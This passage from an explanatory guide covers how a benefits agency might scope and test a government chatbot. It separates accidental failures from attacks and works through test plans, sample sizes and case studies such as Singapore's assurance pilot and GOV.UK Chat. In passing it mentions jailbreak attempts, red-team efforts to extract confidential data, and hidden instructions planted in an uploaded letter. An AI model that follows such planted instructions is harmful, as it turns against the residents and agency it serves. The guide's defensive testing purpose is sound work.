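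A harder objection is that readers may take a pass on the narrow test as a claim of safety. The word "robustness" encourages this. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) noted in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that research on attacks had become so popular that people sometimes used "robustness" to mean only the adversarial kind. In the Bench table, the model with the lowest refusal rate, 76%, has the third-highest robustness score, 69%. An agency that looked only at the robustness column could choose that model believing it was safe. When the scores are kept separate, readers can spot the problem only if they see both or learn that nobody tested for attacks.

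### A shared cause

Separate scores would be less useful if accidents and attacks exposed the same underlying weakness. In a 2019 debate among image recognition researchers, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argued that errors on randomly noisy images and on adversarial examples were signs of the same problem.

Their argument treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. Random noise moves the point a long way in a random direction, while an attacker moves it straight towards the nearest error. For a simple linear classifier, the distance to that error is

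d = −σ z(μ)

where σ is the strength of the noise, μ is the error rate on noisy copies, and z is the same normal-curve function as in the formulas for d′ and c. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In a small colour image made up of 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the ones they tested came close to this relationship. They concluded that a classifier would have to make almost no errors in noise before it could withstand attacks.

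Experiments on whether robustness to attacks and robustness to common image corruptions improve together gave mixed results. Ford and colleagues found that training a network on adversarial examples improved its accuracy on noisy and blurred images. But its accuracy on images with severe changes in contrast was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness were independent. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also found that adversarial training could make networks much worse on foggy or low-contrast images. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that a defence attackers could already bypass still gave substantial protection from common perturbations.

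Even if the two scores had a shared cause, one could not substitute for the other. In the example from Ford and colleagues, the classifier is right on 99% of noisy copies, yet an attacker can make it fail with a change far smaller than the noise. Its average-case score would be excellent even though its worst-case score could be close to zero.

The geometry is hard to apply to chatbots, because a jailbreak often rewrites a whole message instead of changing it slightly. In an LLM application, the setup is a more plausible shared cause. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested the same three attacks on seven models while varying the context that came before the attack. In 18 of the 21 model-attack pairs, the attack succeeded more often with at least one of these contexts than with no prior context. Testing several contexts makes it more likely that one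 will look worse by chance, but the increases were often large. Changes to the setup can also make ordinary answers worse, so one change can affect both robustness and safety scores.

### Can automated judges measure either score?

Both kinds of test usually rely on a language model to grade the replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated safety judges with human labels on replies from four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than guessing. Even when the harmful requests contained no attack, one judge was right about only 45% of one Llama model's replies. Several judges could also agree almost unanimously and be wrong. Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.985 between the scores from two judges, so their results don't depend on which of the two they used, but both judges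 could still be wrong.

The human labels cover unusually hard cases because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. They rated 5,205 of these 6,642 replies as harmless. Most attacks end in an obvious refusal, which a judge should classify easily, so accuracy across all replies would be higher. False alarms still inflate the success rates of attacks, especially those that make thousands of attempts and count a single flagged reply as a success.

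*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is the successor to the draft benchmark that measured the resilience gap. It acknowledges that in earlier work, choices about how to run the evaluation could affect the results, which made it hard to tell whether the systems themselves differed.

Narrow tests are often easier to grade because a judge can compare a reply with a reference answer or look for an admission that the chatbot doesn't know. But GovTech's grader for PolicyBench was less reliable on factuality than on abstention. GovTech checked the grader on replies from GPT-4o, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that safety judges' accuracy varied with the model that wrote the replies. An agency should therefore have people label a sample of its own chatbot's replies before trusting an automated grader.

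Judge errors also distort worst-case scores more than average-case scores, even when no attacker is involved. Suppose the judge in the agency's example wrongly fails 2% of correct answers, independently, and makes no other mistakes. The average-case score falls only from 94% to 92%. But a question passes the worst-case test only if the judge accepts the answers to all ten wordings. If all ten are correct, the chance of that is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the worst-case score falls from 70% to 57%. Someone should check the failures by hand before the agency reports a worst-case score.

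## How is the scope written into a test plan?

A test plan records what a test will cover before anyone sees the results. For the childcare chatbot, the plan must state which failures count towards the robustness score and who tests for the rest. Real agencies already face this task. US states increasingly use AI to manage benefits, and some have chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Advocates warn that there is little evidence of safeguards.

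The test plan in this section is for the version of the invented chatbot that only answers questions. The plan's numbers are also invented, but it divides the work the way real tests do, especially those in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot.

### What organisations tested in Singapore's pilot

AI Verify Foundation and its parent, IMDA, launched the pilot in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that deployed LLM applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each organisation first chose the risks that mattered most to it. They chose inaccuracy, which the pilot grouped with poor robustness and incomplete answers, for 15 applications. They chose unsafe content and breaches of use-case-specific rules for nine each, and security for three. Twelve of the applications served an organisation's own staff, which may explain why so few organisations prioritised security.

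The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot shows what people tested and what they found difficult, but not how well the applications performed.

Ten applications went through non-adversarial simulation and seven through adversarial red teaming. AI Verify Foundation's *Risk Assessment and Test Design* describes simulation as inventing rare but plausible situations and generating test data for them.

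The tests of Changi Airport's chatbot separated the two methods most. AI Verify Foundation records that Prism Eval sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts and ruled factual accuracy out of scope because testing it needs a different method. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations on each topic and checked them for hallucination, toxic speech and over-refusal. Because the second test checked for toxic speech, it could detect some harm to travellers who were not attacking the chatbot.

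The two firms also reported different measures. Prism Eval gave the average number of steps needed to get an unwanted reply, and Guardrails AI gave failure rates by topic. No accepted threshold defined a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot, so the airport operator had to judge the results against its own expectations.

Finding or generating suitable test data was the most common difficulty, affecting 13 of the 17 applications. Four projects had trouble getting enough time from subject experts, and three got inconsistent results from repeated tests. Most testers used only a few hundred cases, and the work often took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes a successor programme that has continued to pair deployers with testers since July 2025.

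### The scope statement

The childcare agency starts its plan with a table that both testing teams sign.

| Part of the scope | The agency's wording |
|---|---|
| System | Release 12 of the public chatbot, with its current model, system prompt, policy pages and filters, and five retrieved passages |
| What must stay stable | The reply gives the correct rule and everything the resident needs to act on it. If the pages don't contain the answer, the chatbot says so. |
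| Setup changes covered | Two retrieved passages instead of five; the provider's next model version |
| Inputs covered | Questions sent in good faith, including misspelt questions, questions spread over several messages and questions the pages don't answer |
| Tolerance | At least 90% correct on ordinary questions; a drop of no more than 5 percentage points after a change; no invented eligibility rules in the sample |
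| Excluded | Inputs designed to get past the safeguards; plain requests for prohibited content; conversations with residents in distress |
| Who tests the exclusions | The adversarial team tests the designed inputs. The safety team tests the other two. Both use release 12. |

IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing, so that nobody can move them to fit the results. An organisation may revise a threshold afterwards, but should have evidence for the change and document it. IMDA also suggests looking at similar applications for a reasonable target. The agency takes its 90% from GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, whose accuracy has risen from 76% to 90% according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The target is comparable only if the agency marks answers as strictly as the British assessors, who call an answer accurate only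 if it meets all the standards for published government content. Many of the answers they marked "inaccurate" dealt with part of the question correctly.

The agency counts an unnecessary "I don't know" as incorrect so that the chatbot can't improve its accuracy score by declining difficult questions. It sets a separate limit for invented eligibility rules because an average can hide a few very bad answers. In ODI's own tests, models were generally accurate on government questions but sometimes significantly wrong.

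The scope statement would need another line if caseworkers used the chatbot to advise residents, because an accurate chatbot is of limited use if caseworkers ignore its good suggestions or accept its bad ones. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measures how a chatbot's suggestions affect the accuracy of caseworkers' guidance.

### Defending the exclusion

The agency also has to justify leaving attacks out. Safety engineers make such arguments in an assurance case, a document that links a claim about a system to the reasoning and evidence for it. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a driverless regional train. It concentrates on the track detector, which marks the pixels of a camera image that show the track.

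To show that the detector is robust enough, they set three sub-goals. Sub-goal G3.1 is a case for treating robustness against adversarial attacks as irrelevant to this use. G3.2 requires the detector to cope with listed conditions such as fog, poor light and dust on the lens. For each condition i, the team collects a set of images Dᵢ and requires

PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ

where PI is a performance score and vᵢ is a threshold that reflects how likely and how severe the condition is. G3.3 requires a search for weaknesses that nobody has listed.

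G3.1 requires a written argument instead of a score, and experts in safety, AI and the application's field must approve that argument. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that the project's risk analysis found the likelihood of such an attack negligible, and that even researchers question the benefit of testing for it. Readers can examine both reasons and disagree with them. If the plan had not mentioned attackers, readers would not know whether the engineers had considered them.

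Neither reason would work for the childcare chatbot. GOV.UK Chat's two pilots recorded 508 jailbreak attempts among about 26,500 questions, or about one in 52. The Government Digital Service reports that its guardrails stopped them all, but an agency can't call the likelihood of attack negligible when attempts are that common. The benefit of testing is also clearer for chatbots, since adaptive attacks have broken defences that had done well on fixed tests.

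The argument for excluding adversarial testing is stronger for an internal tool, but it doesn't always hold. IMDA suggests that adversarial prompts could be less of a concern for a medical chatbot that only staff use. But staff can be attackers too, and in the pilot, the testing firm Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential intellectual property. The argument also fails if an internal tool reads documents from outsiders, such as the applicant's letter with hidden instructions. IMDA recommends a small test even for risks that seem immaterial, which would at least provide some evidence for the exclusion.

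The agency makes the more modest argument that attacks matter but another team is testing for them. That argument fails if the other test is cancelled, uses a different release or omits something that each team expected the other to cover. The plan therefore names the adversarial and safety tests, gives their completion dates and prevents the launch until all the results are in. A safety specialist, an AI specialist and a benefits officer approve the argument. They must reconsider it if the chatbot starts accepting uploaded documents or gains access to residents' records.

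The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) similarly lists reliability, meaning consistent performance and answers, separately from the risk of inappropriate content. The AI Security Institute helped red-team GOV.UK Chat, while content designers and subject experts checked the quality of its answers.

### Building the test matrix

The agency begins with its own logs because they contain questions residents have asked. Logs can also reveal problems no tester thought of. During the GOV.UK Chat pilot, some people phrased questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence, so the developers let it ask clarifying questions.

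Public logs also contain attacks, so the plan needs a rule for removing them. If each of the 508 attempts on GOV.UK Chat was a single message, a random sample of 300 messages would contain about six, with only a 0.3% chance of containing none. The childcare agency draws 400 messages from its October logs. A screener who hasn't seen the chatbot's replies sets aside 8 suspected attacks and 92 out-of-scope questions, leaving 300 ordinary messages. The replies are hidden because a screener who saw them might be tempted to label an embarrassing failure as an attack and remove it from the score.

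An agency without logs could begin with a public set of questions such as CitizenQuery-UK, from *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026). It would need to rewrite the questions for local rules, and it couldn't learn from them which subjects its own residents ask about most.

Logs also contain few questions about rules that have just changed, so benefits officers need to write some. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, updated in October 2026, can help them choose what to cover. It has 459 scenarios about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit, in seven phases from deciding whether to apply to dealing with overpayments and fraud. The best model scored 76.93%, and models did worst on local procedures, recent policy changes and questions that combined several rules.

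The benchmark also has categories too small to give reliable averages. Average scores ranged from 86.1% on certification periods, which had two questions, to 41.2% on denied claims, which had three. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. The agency chooses three difficult topics and writes 50 questions on each.

The test plan includes conversations because single-message tests may underestimate a chatbot that can ask for missing details. In tests without web search, letting models ask follow-up questions raised the average SNAP score from 28.2% to 52.7%. Laban and colleagues found that performance fell when they split complete instructions into several messages. The two results are compatible because the SNAP models gained information from the extra messages, while the models in the earlier study received the same information more slowly.

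| Questions | Source | Number per setup |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Random sample of the October logs | 300 |
| The same questions with typing errors | Errors copied from other log messages | 300 |
| Details spread over several messages | Officers act out conversations from the logs | 50 |
| Answer not in the pages | 50 out-of-scope questions from the logs, and 50 whose source passages the tester has removed | 100 |
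| Foreseeable difficult cases | Officers write 50 questions each on new rules, refused claims and families to whom several rules apply | 150 |

The agency runs all 900 tests on the current setup, on the version with two passages, and on the version with the new model. It changes one thing at a time so it can tell which change caused a drop. It also repeats the 300 ordinary questions on the current setup to see how much the results vary by chance. If something goes wrong, the agency can use the log of retrieved passages to test components separately.

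This makes 3,000 results. If an officer needed two minutes to check each one, marking alone would take 100 hours, as long as many pilot participants spent on their whole test. An automated judge could do most of the marking after officers had checked a sample of its verdicts. The agency should allow time to adjust the judge, since the judges in the Guardrails AI test needed three or four rounds of adjustment.

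The test plan should leave some time unallocated, rather than fill in the whole matrix on the first day, so that testers can change priorities during testing. The Changi testers did this partway through, after noticing recurring patterns in the simulated conversations. Schnitzer and colleagues included G3.3 for the same reason.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose each question has a probability p of producing a certain failure. The probability that it doesn't is 1 − p. If the questions are independent, the probability that none of n questions produces the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

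1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a chance c of seeing one, a tester needs

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

questions, rounded up.

| Failure rate | Questions for a 95% chance of seeing it | Questions for a 99.99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,099 |

The last row shows that 10,000 prompts, the estimate in IMDA's Starter Kit, are too few for a failure rate of 0.01%. With that many, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. IMDA took the estimate from the pilot's main report, where it appears in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI. Ten thousand prompts would produce one such failure on average, which may be how the mistake arose. The estimate would be about right for a failure rate of 0.1%.

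The correction strengthens Mohiuddin's argument that testers can't find rare faults by brute force. Someone who believes the Starter Kit's figure and runs 10,000 prompts without a failure would think they had almost certainly ruled out a fault, when their test had more than a one in three chance of missing it.

The same formula shows what the agency can conclude if it finds no invented eligibility rules in 300 ordinary questions. The highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

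1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The agency can therefore claim that the rate is probably below 1% for questions like those in the sample. If residents ask 10,000 such questions a month, up to 100 replies could still contain an invented rule. One failure in the 300 questions would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the true rate were 0.01%, a test of this size would have only a 3% chance of producing any failures.

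The calculation holds only if the 300 questions are independent. Ten wordings of each of 30 questions would also produce 300 replies, but a missing policy page could make all ten wordings of a question fail. Such a test would measure the effect of wording better but cover less of the range of questions that residents ask. Small samples per topic can also miss rare faults. The Changi case study describes about 100 conversations per topic as "statistically robust", but a sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one conversation out of 100.

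The limit doesn't apply to attacks, because they aren't a random sample. The formula would put the success rate below 0.6% if applied to the 508 blocked attempts on GOV.UK Chat, but that count includes only the attempts that somebody noticed.

### Sorting the failures

A tester first checks that each failure is real, because IMDA warns that a very low score sometimes comes from a faulty automated judge. The tester then gives each real failure one or more of three labels.

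| Label | Example | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The chatbot quotes last year's income limit. | The robustness team, which checks the retrieved passages first |
| Harmful | A parent's misspelt question about a fever brings an unsafe dose of medicine. | The safety team, on the same day, with the full conversation and a record of the setup |
| Suspected attack | A user in the logs tries five spellings of a request that the chatbot has refused. | The adversarial team, which reproduces the attempt and tries variations |

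The unsafe dose gets both the first and second labels. It stays in the robustness score because the tester asked an ordinary question with a typing error, and it goes to the safety team because a wrong dose could hurt a child. The agency blocks the release until the safety team has investigated, whatever the overall score. The third label depends on whether somebody seems to have chosen the wording to get past the safeguards, as in the rule for borderline inputs. The agency leaves suspected attacks out of the robustness score but reports how many it removed.

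IMDA advises repeating the full set of tests after changing the system prompt, because fixing one kind of failure may cause another. The Government Digital Service avoids fixes aimed at particular questions because GOV.UK Chat covers hundreds of thousands of pages. The childcare agency should likewise fix the cause of a failure and include some new questions in the next test. Otherwise, its chatbot could pass the test and still answer similar questions badly.

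### Reporting the results

The agency's report could read as follows:

> In November 2026 we tested release 12 of the childcare chatbot for non-malicious failures. It correctly answered 282 of 300 ordinary questions from the October logs (94%; 95% interval 91% to 96%), which meets our 90% target. None of its 300 replies invented an eligibility rule, so the rate for similar questions is probably below 1%. When we added typing errors, it answered 273 correctly, a drop of 3 percentage points (interval 0 to 6), so we cannot yet say whether the true drop is within our limit of 5. It said it did not know the answer to 47 of 50 out-of-scope questions and 34 of 50 questions whose source passages we had removed. With two retrieved passages instead of five, it answered 252 of the ordinary questions correctly, a drop of 10 points (interval 6 to 14), so we rejected that setting. We removed 8 suspected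 attacks from the log sample. This test does not measure how well the chatbot resists attacks or how it handles harmful requests or residents in distress. The adversarial and safety teams will report on those separately, and we will not launch the release before they do.

A full report would add the other rows of the matrix and the results for the new model. This paragraph avoids calling the chatbot "robust" or "safe" because a reader could take either word to cover attacks. It reports the two abstention results separately because their combined score of 81% would hide how often the chatbot answers when a passage is missing.

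The result for typing errors is inconclusive even though the measured drop is within the 5-point limit. Suppose 15 questions were answered correctly only without the errors and 6 only with them. The drop is then 9 questions out of 300, or 3 points, but chance could have moved it by 3 points in either direction. If the same pattern continued, the agency would need about 665 pairs of questions in total to show that the drop was below 5 points. It could draw the extra questions from the November logs.

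The figures apply only to release 12. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change to the model, system prompt or architecture, and running a smaller selection at scheduled reviews. A change in the subsidy rules should also trigger a new test of the childcare chatbot, because some answers that officers marked correct in November would then be wrong.
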